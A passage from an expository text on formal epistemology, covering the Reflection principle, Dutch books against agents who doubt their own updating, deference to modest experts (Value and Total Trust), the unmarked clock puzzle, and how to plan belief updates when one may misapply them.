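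Zollman and Dorst test both versions in three betting set-ups. In the first, the agent posts prices equal to her credences, and the bookie chooses which tickets to buy or sell. Today he buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If she posts a price of $1 tomorrow, he does nothing and collects on his ticket. If she posts 50 cents again, the coin must have landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets on heads for a total of $1. She loses 50 cents either way.

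In the second set-up, the bookie proposes the bets and the agent accepts any that seem fair. Today he buys ten $1 tickets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, the coin landed heads, and she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, it landed tails, so he sells her twenty tickets on heads for $10, and she loses $5 overall.

The unstable agent cannot protect herself in either case, but the agent who doesn't know her credences can, by paying attention to what she does. If she is about to post a price of 50 cents, or has just refused a ticket for 99 cents, she can infer that she is unsure and hence that the coin landed tails. But she then knows how it landed and no longer violates Reflection, so her violation lasts only until she does something that reveals her credence.

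In the third set-up, the bookie must decide today which bets he will offer on each day, and can't respond to what the agent does. The table shows two bets that exploit the unstable agent.

| | Heads, and she is certain of it | Heads, but she is unsure | Tails, and she is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | 0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

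Today she gives no credence to the middle column, so the first bet looks worth 50 cents to her. If she is unsure tomorrow, she will give the middle and last columns equal credence, so the second bet will look worth $2. She loses at least $1. No such book exists against the agent who doesn't know her credences. This second agent expects her later credences either to match her present ones or to be certain and correct, so leaving a decision to them never seems worse to her than deciding now.

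### Why it matters whether she acts on her credences

All three set-ups assume that the agent knows she will act exactly as her credences recommend. If so, she can learn her credences from her actions as reliably as from a perfect brain scanner, and any ignorance of them should soon disappear. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such ignorance can support a lasting violation of Reflection only if the link between credence and action is unreliable.

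They suggest two models of such a link. In one, a random error changes the number a person acts on each time she consults her credence. In the other, she samples a few imagined cases and bases her choice on the proportion in which the claim is true. In either model, someone who takes an even-odds bet might be only 40% confident, so she can't infer her exact credence from the bet.

This also helps them answer an objection that van Fraassen raised in 2023. He pointed out that someone who doesn't know her own credences could say, absurdly, that a claim is 40% likely but that she has no idea how likely she thinks it is. According to Zollman and Dorst, this sounds absurd only because we assume that her first statement reliably expresses her credence. She could quite naturally say that her best guess is 40%, but that she might really think 30% or 50%.

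Dutch books are hard to define when a person's credences don't reliably determine which bets she accepts, because no loss is certain if she might refuse a bet at random. Even someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would sometimes refuse one of the bets that exploit her. Zollman and Dorst consider ignoring the random errors and judging the underlying credences, but they leave open how much the bookie and the agent should then be allowed to learn from the agent's actions.

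None of this excuses Ann. Like the unstable agent, she knows when she is 0.9 confident, so a bookie can exploit her too in the third set-up, with the version of the third bet that is void unless her credence is 0.9. Zollman and Dorst call the unstable agent incoherent and arguably irrational, but their verdict applies to the unstable agent's present and later credences taken together, so it doesn't follow that the present ones are at fault.

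They also show what happens if their agent tries to satisfy Reflection by changing only her present credence. Suppose she raises it from 1/2 to 3/4 to match her expected later credence. She will become certain if the coin lands heads and stay at 3/4 if it lands tails, so her expected later credence rises to about 0.94. However often she repeats the adjustment, her present and expected later credences will match only if she is already certain that a fair coin will land heads.

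Something similar happens to Ann. Let x be her present credence in a second head given a first head. If she conditionalizes after seeing a first head, she will move to x, and if she overreacts, she will move to 0.9. To obey Reflection in both cases, she must now expect a second head with probability x in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Averaging the two cases then gives

x = 3/4 × x + 1/4 × 0.9,

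and the only solution is x = 0.9. She could obey Reflection only by believing now that one head justifies 0.9 confidence in another. The answer is the same for any ε above zero. So even a tiny chance of overreacting would require her to adopt the overreaction in advance, which is a strong reason to think that her distrust is not the mistake.

### What Ann has to get right now

Ann's doubt is coherent only if all her present credences, including those about her own later credences, obey the laws of probability. For example, given what she thinks about the later credences she might have, her present credence in a second head must be 1/2. If it were 0.6 and those views stayed the same, a bookie could exploit her today, without waiting for the coin to land.

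She must also treat the jump to 0.9 as a prediction, not a plan. If she intended to make it, she would be adopting a policy that makes no sense given what she now believes, which is the kind of incoherence Briggs rightly wanted to exclude.

Finally, she must take the prediction into account when she chooses. If she can pay less than $7 to make sure she refuses the bookie's third bet, she should.

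Coherence doesn't require her to satisfy Reflection, and it doesn't determine how large ε should be. Someone with a long record of careful updating could meet all these conditions while being 99% sure that she will overreact next time. Her doubt would be coherent, but it would be unreasonable because she would be ignoring her record.

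## When can you defer to a judge who may doubt itself?

Ann can coherently refuse to trust her later self completely, but she would be wrong to ignore her, since her later self will have seen the first flip. She needs a standard of deference less demanding than Reflection, and it should work for other judges too. A judge is any source of credences she might act on instead of her own, such as a later self, a better-informed friend or the credences her evidence supports. Dorst and colleagues call such a source an expert, and they want a standard that allows for modest experts, which aren't certain that they are the expert.

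### Why Reflection rules out modest judges

Suppose either Iris or Omar is better informed about some subject. You think each is equally likely to be, and you want to defer to whichever one is. Iris is 70% confident that she is better informed. Omar is 60% confident that he is, so he is 40% confident that Iris is.

| | If Iris is better informed | If Omar is better informed |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Iris | Omar |
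| The judge's credence that it is Iris | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The judge's credence that it is Omar | 0.3 | 0.6 |

According to Reflection, on the supposition that the judge has a credence of 0.7 that Iris is the judge, you should have that credence too. But only Iris has that credence, so on that supposition she is the judge, and the laws of probability require you to be certain that she is the better informed. Similarly, on the supposition that the judge's credence is 0.4, your credence that Iris is the judge should be zero.

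Changing the numbers in the table wouldn't help. If you suppose that the judge has a particular set of credences, then under that supposition you must be certain that the judge has them. Reflection tells you to adopt those credences under the same supposition, so they must include certainty that they are the judge's. A judge who has them is therefore certain of its own credences, and so isn't modest. This holds for any credences you think the judge might have, so you can't satisfy Reflection towards a judge who might, for all you know, be modest. The table has the same numbers as Dorst and colleagues' example of ambiguous evidence.

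A later self can also be a modest judge, like Zollman and Dorst's agent, who might not know whether she is certain of heads or only 1/2 confident. Ann's later self, by contrast, will be an immodest judge. Ann is modest about updating today, but after the flip she will know exactly how confident she is.

### The unmarked clock

Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, shows that the same conflict can arise from a glance at a clock. The clock has no markings and reads 12:17. Given your eyesight, you are justified in being 99% confident that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18, but you can't tell which, so you give each a credence of about 1/3. You know that your eyesight is this accurate, and that if the clock had read 12:18, you should have spread your confidence over 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19 in the same way.

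Let H be the claim that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. How confident of H should you be?

| Time on the clock | Credence in H that your evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 12:16 | about 66% |
| 12:17 | 99% |
| 12:18 | about 66% |

You are 99% confident of H, but you think this is the right credence only if the time is exactly 12:17, which you doubt. On average, you expect the right credence to be about 77%. So you are certain your credence is not too low, and you think it is probably too high.

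That sounds irrational. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, discusses an earlier version of the puzzle and contrasts two kinds of self-doubt. Ava is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat, but doubts that 70% is exactly what her evidence supports. She has no more reason to think it too high than too low, so her doubt is not grounds for changing it. Brayden has the same credence but learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of outcomes he dislikes, and a Democratic win is one of them. He should lower his credence. Someone looking at the clock seems to be in Brayden's position, yet her credences also seem to be the right ones for someone with her eyesight.

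Elga's solution is to replace the principle that makes them look wrong. Rational Reflection applies Reflection to ideally rational credences, meaning those that are perfectly rational for a person in her situation. If P is her credence function and P′ is one that might be ideal, it requires that

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H).

Elga asks us to think of the credence functions that might be ideal as a panel of people who might be the true expert. Sherlock is on the panel. What should you believe on the supposition that Sherlock is the expert and many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow? You shouldn't simply adopt his credence in rain, because he may not know about the umbrellas. You should adopt the credence he would have if he did. In the same way, he may not know that he is the expert, so you should adopt the credences he would have if he learned it. This gives New Rational Reflection:

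P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

The new principle allows modesty. Supposing that Iris is the better informed, you should be certain that she is, as she would be if she found out. The principle also lets the clock's viewer keep her 99% credence. Supposing that the ideal credence in H is 66%, the time must be 12:16 or 12:18, so H is true and she should be certain of it.

Someone who thinks her credence is probably too high can still violate the principle. Elga's Pangloss is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, but he thinks the ideal credence is equally likely to be 99% or 66%. His 99% is the average of his credences in success given each possibility, so both must be close to 99%. He is therefore almost certain of success even on the supposition that his evidence supports only 66%. That would make sense only if the low ideal credence were a sign of success, as it is in the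 clock case.

Elga also derives a special case of the principle by imagining a person who is about to learn which credences are ideal and who knows she will conditionalize on what she learns. Ann can't use this derivation, because she isn't certain she will conditionalize, but she can still accept the argument from the panel.

### Is the viewer's error random or systematic?

McCutcheon (2018) objects in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* that the puzzle involves confusing random error with systematic error. Suppose a doctor is 80% confident that her patient has hepatitis because 80% of patients with exactly these symptoms have it. Her error is random, because her evidence doesn't separate the patients who have hepatitis from those who don't, but her credence matches the proportion who do. Her error would be systematic if her credence differed from that proportion.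 McCutcheon holds that ideal agents make only random errors.

In the puzzle, the time on the clock determines the viewer's evidence, so anyone with exactly the evidence that 12:17 produces is looking at a clock that reads 12:17. By the standard that vindicates the doctor, an ideal viewer would be certain of 12:17, and a credence of 1/3 is systematically too low.

Real glances don't work like this, because a hand at 12:17 sometimes looks to be at 12:16. So what the viewer should believe depends on how the hand looks to her and what else she knows, not on where it is. She can be unsure of the time and still know exactly what her evidence supports, in which case she isn't modest and she satisfies the old principle.

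This is a good criticism of the clock story, which assumes that the hand's position alone determines what the viewer should believe. But McCutcheon also wants to show that an ideally rational person is always certain that her credences are ideal. In Elga's counterexample, ground control warns a pilot, Bill, of a 99% chance that low oxygen is about to make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. In fact, his air stays normal. According to McCutcheon, Bill may doubt how accurately he reads a clock, but if he is ideally rational, he should be certain that his credences are ideal. This seems too much to ask of someone who has just had that warning. The conclusion follows only because McCutcheon defines ideal credences by what is true in situations that match one's own exactly, including in one's credences.

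In *Evidence*, Dorst gives a further reason to think that people should sometimes be unsure what their evidence supports. You and Disa look at two spoons, and you know that you both have the same evidence about which is longer. You are confident that the top one is longer, but she isn't. If you were certain that the evidence supported your confidence, her doubt would show only that she had misjudged the evidence, and you could ignore it. So if her doubt should make you any less confident, you can't have been certain that the evidence supported your confidence.

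In any case, McCutcheon's objection concerns only ideally rational credences. Iris can doubt that she is better informed than Omar whatever ideal rationality requires.

### A judge who is always wrong

New Rational Reflection specifies what to think on the supposition that the judge has particular credences, but it does very little to ensure that those credences are good. Suppose that Iris and Omar are each 80% confident that the *other* is better informed, and that the judge is whichever of them is in fact better informed. The judge is then badly wrong about who is better informed. Yet you satisfy the principle, because either of them would become certain of being the better informed on learning that they were.

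If you had to bet $1 at even odds on whether Iris or Omar is better informed, you would expect to break even by guessing. If you let the judge choose, you would be certain to lose, because the judge, whether Iris or Omar, is the better informed of the two and would bet on the other.

Dorst and colleagues accept that the new principle is necessary for deference, but use these numbers to show that it isn't sufficient. The clock example, which may seem less artificial, has the same feature. As in Ahmed and Salow's case for not looking, the viewer always favours the wrong answer about whether the number of minutes is odd or even. Elga may be right that the viewer's credences are rational, but nobody should rely on them to bet on odd or even.

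### Letting the judge decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a practical test called Value. You value a judge if, for every set of options, you expect to do at least as well by letting the judge choose as by taking any one option yourself. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The judge chooses the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from the judge's credences and your utilities. If the judge is the evidence, you can imagine an agent who acts on whatever credences the evidence supports.

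The alternative to letting the judge choose is to choose now, using your present credences. You might do better still if you could hear the judge's opinion first and then decide for yourself, but Value doesn't cover that option.

You should value the original Iris and Omar, who gave themselves credences of 0.7 and 0.6. Your own credence is 1/2, so whichever of them is the judge is closer to the truth than you. The judge is therefore sure to win the even-odds bet that the other pair were sure to lose.

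Whether you should value a judge also depends on what you already believe. Suppose you were 80% confident that Iris is the better informed. A bet on her that wins $1 or loses $3 would be worth $0.20 to you. Iris, with a credence of 0.7, would decline it, and so would Omar, with a credence of 0.4, so you would do better to decide for yourself.

Value can hold even when your credence differs from your expectation of the judge's. Your credence in Iris is 0.5, but you expect the judge's to be 0.55, the average of 0.7 and 0.4. Value can also fail when the two are equal, as it does with the pair who are always wrong, where your expectation is exactly 0.5.

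When the judge is your later self, valuing her also gives you limited protection against Dutch books. If a bookie must fix in advance the bets he will offer before and after you update, and must let you refuse any of them, he can guarantee that you lose money if and only if you don't value your later self. This resembles the set-up in which Zollman and Dorst could exploit only the agent with unstable opinions.

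### Total Trust

Checking every possible decision would take forever, so it would help to know how your credences must relate to the judge's. Dorst's starting point is that learning the judge's exact credence in a claim can count against the claim. If the judge's credence in Iris is exactly 0.4, you can infer that the judge is Omar. But learning that it is *at least* 0.4 tells you nothing you didn't know, and learning that it is at least 0.7 tells you that the judge is Iris. If a judge's credences track the truth, learning that one of them is above some level should never lower your confidence. Dorst therefore weakens Reflection to Simple Trust. For any claim q and any number t,

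π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where π gives your credences and P gives the judge's, whatever they are.

Simple Trust also implies that if the judge's credence is at most t, yours should be at most t. This doesn't bring back Reflection, because your credence need not be t when the judge's is exactly t. You might trust the judge on learning only that its credence is at least t, or only that it is at most t, while learning both tells you something further, such as that the judge is Omar.

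Dorst strengthened the principle to cover conditional credences and conjectured that the result, Trust, was equivalent to Value. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample with three possibilities and a bet that you can take or leave.

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the bet | $29 | −$3 | −$13 | |
| Your credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −$0.26 |
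| The judge's credences in possibility 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | $6.90 |
| The judge's credences in possibility 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | $0.30 |
| The judge's credences in possibility 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.60 |

You satisfy Trust for every claim and every conditional claim, but the judge will accept the bet whatever happens, and you expect to lose 26 cents on it. Satisfying Trust is not enough because decisions depend on estimates of how much an option will pay, not only on the probabilities of single claims.

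Total Trust extends the idea to estimates. Let X be any quantity whose value you may not know, such as the payoff of a bet. Write E_π(X) for your estimate of X, meaning your expectation of it, and E(X) for the judge's, whatever it is. You totally trust the judge if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The judge in the table fails this test because its estimate of the payoff is sure to be at least $0.30, but your estimate is −$0.26.

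Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. To see why Value requires Total Trust, suppose you violate Total Trust. Then for some X and t, your estimate of X, given that the judge's estimate is at least t, is below t. Suppose the judge can choose either X or a fixed sum slightly less than t but more than your conditional estimate. If the sum is close enough to t, the judge will take X when the judge's estimate is at least t, and the fixed sum otherwise. You expect to get less than the fixed sum in the first case and exactly that sum in the second, so you would rather take the sum yourself than let the judge choose, which violates Value.

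The other half of the proof starts with a case where you don't value the judge, because some option looks better to you than letting the judge choose. Your estimate of the gain from taking that option instead of whatever the judge chooses is therefore above zero. If the judge's estimate of this gain is sure to be zero or less, you already violate Total Trust.

Otherwise, the judge might expect some option to do better than whatever the judge will choose. This is possible only for a modest judge, who can't be sure which choice the judge will make. Among all the credences the judge might have, find the highest expected gain from any option and call it t. Anyone who expects that option to gain as much as t must also like it best, because a better option would promise an even larger gain. So whenever the judge's estimate is at least t, the judge takes that very option, and the actual gain is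 zero. Your estimate in those cases is therefore zero, which is less than t, and you violate Total Trust. (This assumes that the judge always has a single favourite. Dorst and colleagues deal with ties separately.)

### Expecting the judge to be more accurate

A natural reason to let someone decide for you is that you expect her to be closer to the truth than you are. Dorst and colleagues show that you totally trust a judge about a quantity if and only if you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on *every* proper measure of accuracy. A measure is proper if everyone who uses it expects her own estimate to be more accurate than any other particular estimate. Squared distance from the truth is a proper measure, but plain distance isn't.

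A judge who looks more accurate than you on one measure may still not be safe to defer to. Suppose Ann were sure to move to 0.75 after a first head and to 0.25 after a first tail, a milder overreaction than 0.9. On the squared measure, she expects an error of about 0.23 from her later self and 0.25 from her present credence of 1/2, so her later self looks more accurate. But after a first head, her later self would accept a bet on a second head that wins $2 or loses $5, which breaks even at about 0.71. By Ann's present conditional credences, that bet loses $0.33 on average. A proper measure that gave most of its weight to errors near 0.71 would rate her present credence as more accurate.

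We must also measure the accuracy of estimates, not just of credences in single claims. In the three-possibility example, you expect the judge to be more accurate than you about every claim, but not about the bet's payoff.

Molinari (2023) gives a more direct proof for a person's estimates taken as a whole in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*. The proof uses a type of accuracy measure due to the philosopher Jason Konek, which counts the bets a person would wrongly accept or reject based on her credences and weights each by the amount she would lose or miss. If accuracy is already a kind of success at choosing bets, it is much less surprising that trusting someone's accuracy and trusting her decisions amount to the same thing.

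### Which judges can anyone trust?

According to Dorst and colleagues, you can defer to a judge when two conditions hold. First, each set of credences the judge might have must be "modestly informed". This means that it is an average of the credences someone who held it would have on learning that it was the judge's, and the other sets she thinks the judge might have. Second, your own credences must be an average of the sets the judge might have. If the first condition fails, you can't defer to the judge, whatever you believed beforehand.

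Iris's credence of 0.7 that she is the better informed meets this condition, because it lies between Omar's 0.4 and the 1 she would move to if she learned that she was. Omar's 0.4 lies between Iris's 0.7 and the zero he would move to if he learned that he was the better informed. Your own credence must then be between 0.4 and 0.7, which is why you couldn't defer at 0.8. In the pair who are always wrong, Iris has a credence of 0.2 in herself, which isn't between 1 and Omar's 0.8, so nobody can defer to that pair.

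With more candidates, the condition also restricts how a judge distributes her doubts. Suppose the best-informed judge might be Iris, Omar or Noor, and each is 50% confident of being the best informed. Iris and Noor each split the remaining 50% equally between the other two. The condition holds if Omar gives 5/16 to Iris and 3/16 to Noor, but not if he gives them 6/16 and 2/16.

The problem shows up in a bet that pays $5 if Iris is the best informed, but loses $1 if Omar is and $10 if Noor is. Iris values the bet at −$0.25 and Noor at −$4, so both decline. Omar's credence is 6/16 that Iris is the best informed and 2/16 that Noor is, so he values the bet at about $0.13 and accepts. But he gets to choose only if he is the best informed, and then he loses $1. With his original credences, he would have declined.

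Dorst and colleagues' condition doesn't determine how much weight a judge should give to her doubts. Suppose several people reason from the same evidence and get different answers. The condition permits the one who reasoned correctly to keep her answer. It also permits them all to settle on the same compromise, or anything in between.

It does rule out a simplified version of the clock, in which the viewer is certain that the hand is within one position of where it points. At 12:17 she is certain of H, but she also thinks the time may be 12:18, in which case she shouldn't be certain of H. Dorst and colleagues point out that a judge who deserves complete deference must satisfy positive access, which means that a judge who is certain of something is also certain of being certain of it. If we should always defer to our evidence, evidence can't work like this clock. One could instead conclude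 that some evidence doesn't deserve deference, which would fit Ahmed and Salow's advice not to look.

### Ann's later self as a judge

Ann's later self is an immodest judge because she will know her own credences. For immodest judges, Value and Reflection are equivalent, so Total Trust doesn't make complete deference easier for Ann. But Total Trust becomes less demanding than Reflection if Ann considers only some decisions.

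Suppose Ann is either a sure overweighter, who will move to 0.9 after a first head and 0.1 after a first tail, or a sure underweighter, who will move to 0.6 after a first head and 0.4 after a first tail. For bets whose payoffs depend only on the second flip, she needs to check only her credence in a second head.

| Type of updater | If her later credence in a second head is | Ann's present credence should be | It is |
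|---|---|---|---|
| Overweighter | at least 0.9 | at least 0.9 | 2/3 |
| Overweighter | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Underweighter | at least 0.6 | at least 0.6 | 2/3 |
| Underweighter | at most 0.4 | at most 0.4 | 1/3 |

The overweighter fails in both cases. She would fail even if her chance of reaching 0.9 were small, since Ann's correction doesn't depend on that chance. The underweighter passes because Ann agrees with her that a second head is at least 60% likely, though they disagree about the exact number. This fits Whitmeyer's finding that underreaction never makes information harmful when payoffs depend only on what the evidence is about.

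The underweighter fails once the payoffs can also depend on the first flip, as they do in Neth's bets. Suppose a bet wins $5 if the second flip lands tails, loses $3 if it lands heads, and is void if the first flip lands tails. After a first head, the underweighter values the bet at 0.4 × $5 − 0.6 × $3, or $0.20, and accepts, but it is then worth 1/3 × $5 − 2/3 × $3, or −$0.33, by Ann's prior. Before the first flip, Ann therefore expects to lose about 17 cents by leaving the decision to her later self.

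### Trusting a judge on some questions

Most deference is limited to certain questions. People rely on a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference and define it relative to a question. You value a judge with respect to a question if you would let her make any decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer. Ann should trust an underweighting self about how the second flip will land, but not about how both flips will land. (Gallow, in *Local and global deference*, uses "local" differently, for deferring to an expert's probability for a single claim as opposed to the expert's whole probability function.)

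Local trust is compatible with some overconfidence. *Local Trust*, a 2025 post in the series *Deference and Delegation*, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | always |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | never |

Your own credence in rain is 40%. When Alice is 75% confident, you should be only 70% confident, so you don't satisfy Reflection. But when she is *at least* 75% confident, you should be exactly 75% confident, because those days include the ones when she is certain and right. She passes the other thresholds too, so you should let her make any bet on rain.

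Suppose the bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. If you were 40% confident of rain, you would decline it. Alice accepts it when she is 75% confident, a mistake that costs her $2 on average. But she also accepts it when she is certain, and then she wins $28. Averaged over all days, her decisions are worth $1.20. Ann's overweighting self has no such wins to offset her mistakes, because her credence never exceeds 0.9, and 0.9 is always too high.

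You would do better still if you could hear Alice's forecast before deciding for yourself, because you would then take the bet only when she was certain, for an average gain of about $1.87. *Local Trust* concludes that your own view of how to read someone's judgment can be useful even when that judgment is better than yours. If Ann underweights her evidence, she should use her card in the same way. Without a card, she should leave bets on the second flip to her later self. If she has one and will follow it, she should bet using its 2/3, which would lead her to accept some good bets that she would refuse at 0.6.

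These examples all assume that the judge wants what you want. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop that assumption to ask when people should let AI systems make decisions for them. They prove that you should hand over every decision in a rich enough range only if learning the judge's beliefs and values would lead you to share its preferences. They argue that for a narrower range, it can be worth relying on a judge whose values differ from yours if it is sufficiently accurate. The same point applies to later selves. Ann's later self still wants to win money, so Ann only has to worry about her later self's credences. An investor who expects bad news to make her more risk-averse also has to ask whether she wants her later self's preferences to govern the choice.

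## What updating rule should you plan on if you may misapply it?

Besides deciding how far to trust her later self, Ann can choose a rule now for responding to whatever she learns, and try to follow it. Even if conditionalization, the obvious choice, would serve her best when applied correctly, it may be a poor rule to attempt if she is likely to misapply it.

### The most accurate plan

An update plan assigns a set of credences to each finding an agent might learn. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalizing is the plan with the highest expected accuracy, calculated with the agent's present credences. Their result holds for every proper measure of accuracy.

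With squared error, the reason is simple. Suppose that by her present conditional credences a finding would justify a credence of p in some claim, and a plan tells her to adopt x. Given that finding, her expected squared error is

p × (1 − x)² + (1 − p) × x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on the plan, and it is zero when x equals p. So the best plan is to adopt, for each finding, her credence conditional on that finding. This is why Ann's card had a lower expected error (0.22) than a jump to 0.9 (0.28).

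An agent who uses a proper measure of accuracy expects her present credences to be more accurate than any other particular set. She can still expect a plan for changing them to do better because, as Carr explains, a plan is more like a gamble than a particular set of credences. The credences she ends up with depend on what she learns.

A plan to be certain of whatever is true would have no error, but it would require an agent to respond to information she doesn't have. Greaves and Wallace therefore compare only plans that depend on the agent's evidence. They also assume she is certain that exactly one of the possible findings is true and that she will learn that one. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, proves that without these conditions, the best plan on learning E is to conditionalize on having learned E, instead of on E itself. Someone who glanced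 at an unmarked clock would then have to infer where the hand points from which impression she got, even though she can't tell that impression from similar ones. Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, notes that the accuracy argument seems to imply that it is never rational to be unsure what one's evidence is.

The proof evaluates each plan from the agent's point of view before she learns anything, by the accuracy she would have if she carried it out. Topey, following Richard Pettigrew, points out in *Best Laid Plans* that we need a further premise to show that she should actually conditionalize once she learns E, namely that if she ought to plan on a rule beforehand, she ought to follow it afterwards. This premise isn't obvious, because by then the credences that recommended the plan are out of date.

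### A pilot short of oxygen

Schoenfield's main example is Aisha, a pilot who wonders on Monday whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but it takes a complicated calculation to find out which. She concludes that she has enough, and this is in fact what they support. Then she realizes that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Suppose that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer 60% of the time. (Schoenfield's own figure is 50%.)

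The warning about oxygen is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Calibrationists think Aisha's confidence should match her expected reliability, so she should be 60% confident that she has enough fuel, while steadfasters think she should stay at 99%.

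The result about plans supports the steadfasters. At home on Sunday, Aisha has no reason to think her brain state on Monday will affect how much fuel is in the tank. So her credence that she will have enough, given those dial readings, is 0.99 whether or not she also supposes she will be impaired. Conditionalizing would therefore keep her at 0.99, and if she carried out that plan, her expected squared error would be only about 0.01.

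Christensen had noticed this kind of mismatch and suggested that it might involve changes in what a person knows about the time. On Monday, Aisha learns what she would express as "I am impaired now", which makes her doubt the reasoning she has just done. Schoenfield replies that, from Aisha's point of view on Sunday, learning this on Monday just amounts to being impaired on Monday, so the best plan is still to stay at 0.99. Topey thinks Schoenfield's formula gives the wrong results for evidence of this kind.

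Ann knows that her conditional credence is 2/3 and can write it on a card, but Aisha hasn't worked out which answer her Sunday credences favour given the dial readings. She can't defer to her prior if she needs her impaired reasoning to find out what it implies. If she had done the calculation at home and written down the result, she could rely on it in the air however little oxygen she had.

### Following a plan and making one

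Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who planned the moon holiday would probably end up unhappy at home. To find the best plan to make, an agent asks how accurate she would be as a result of adopting each plan, allowing for the chance that she will fail to carry it out.

If Aisha plans to be 99% confident of whatever the dials support, she will end up 99% confident of whatever answer she reaches. She will be right 60% of the time, with a squared error of 0.0001, and wrong 40% of the time, with a squared error of 0.98. Replacing p with her reliability of 0.6 in the earlier formula gives the expected error of any such plan.

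| Credence Aisha plans to have in the answer she reaches | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 (ignoring the calculation) | 0.25 |

So planning to be steadfast is much worse than planning to calibrate, although actually being steadfast would be much better. Unless Aisha expected to be right at least 75% of the time, she would do better to ignore her calculation than to plan on a credence of 0.99. At 60%, the calculation helps her very little even if she discounts it perfectly.

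Perhaps someone who planned to be steadfast would notice the danger, realize that she didn't know which answer the dials supported, and stay at 0.5. Schoenfield replies that even then the plan would have no advantage over calibrating. With these numbers it would be slightly worse.

Steel (2018), in *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It*, applies similar reasoning to disagreement between peers, people who are equally well informed and capable. Opponents of compromise say we should still respond to the evidence that favours our own side. Steel answers that we can foresee that trying to do so will make us less accurate, so we should ignore that evidence and move towards our peers' opinions.

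### Do the two standards really differ?

Greaves and Wallace compare only the updating rules that are available to an agent. On Topey's reading, a rule is available if the agent can reasonably be sure that she would carry it out if she committed to it. Topey argues that following an available rule and planning to follow it have the same expected accuracy.

If an agent plans on an unavailable rule, she will end up following a different one. That other rule is available, since she can follow it by trying to follow the first, so the comparison of rules to follow already includes it. In Aisha's case, "be 99% confident of what the dials support" is unavailable. If she tries to follow it, she will in effect follow "be 99% confident of the answer I reach", which does worse than "be 60% confident of the answer I reach" on either standard.

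An agent may be unsure how her attempt to update will turn out. Topey represents this by letting a rule be a probability distribution over ordinary rules, as if the agent were choosing between them at random. When ε, Ann's chance of overreacting, is 1/4, her attempt to conditionalize is a mixture with a 3/4 chance of following the card and a 1/4 chance of jumping to 0.9. Its expected error is the weighted average of 0.222 and 0.277, or about 0.236. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so no mixture of available rules has a lower expected error than the best of them. This holds whether the agent randomizes on purpose or is merely uncertain how she will update. Topey compares this result with a theorem that Pettigrew published in 2020.

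Topey concludes that Schoenfield and Steel's disagreement with Greaves and Wallace is really about how idealized an agent to consider. Greaves and Wallace have in mind someone who has no cognitive limitations and is certain that she has none. Topey, like Christensen, thinks that even a perfect reasoner might be unsure that she is one.

This seems right, but it makes less difference to Ann than it may appear. Topey counts a rule as available only if the agent is sure that she would carry it out. So if she has even a tiny doubt about her updating, conditionalizing is not strictly available to her, though trying to conditionalize is. She therefore still has to work out what credences each attempt would leave her with, and Schoenfield's question is the more convenient way to put this.

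### Aiming low

*Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White 2020) considers the objection that planning around one's own mistakes in action can seem to excuse them. White argues that imperfect agents are responsible for managing themselves, which requires them to consider how they are liable to go wrong, but that coping responsibly with an expected failure differs from evading responsibility for it. Ann would be evading responsibility if she planned on 0.9 because she expected to end up there anyway, whereas aiming lower in order to end up at 2/3 is a way of coping.

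Suppose she always gives the first flip 3.17 times the weight she intends, which would turn an intended credence of 2/3 after a first head into 0.9. She should then aim for about 0.55, because she will end up at 2/3. This is the best plan to make because she will misapply it. If she followed it exactly, she would update too little.

If she overreacts only sometimes, aiming for 0.55 will leave her too cautious the rest of the time. The table gives her expected squared error for three targets, again assuming that whether she overreacts is unrelated to how the second flip lands.

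| Ann aims for | Where she ends up if she overreacts | Error if ε = 1/10 | Error if ε = 1/4 | Error if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.2277 | 0.2358 | 0.2767 |
| 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.2284 | 0.2288 | 0.2310 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.2336 | 0.2317 | 0.2222 |

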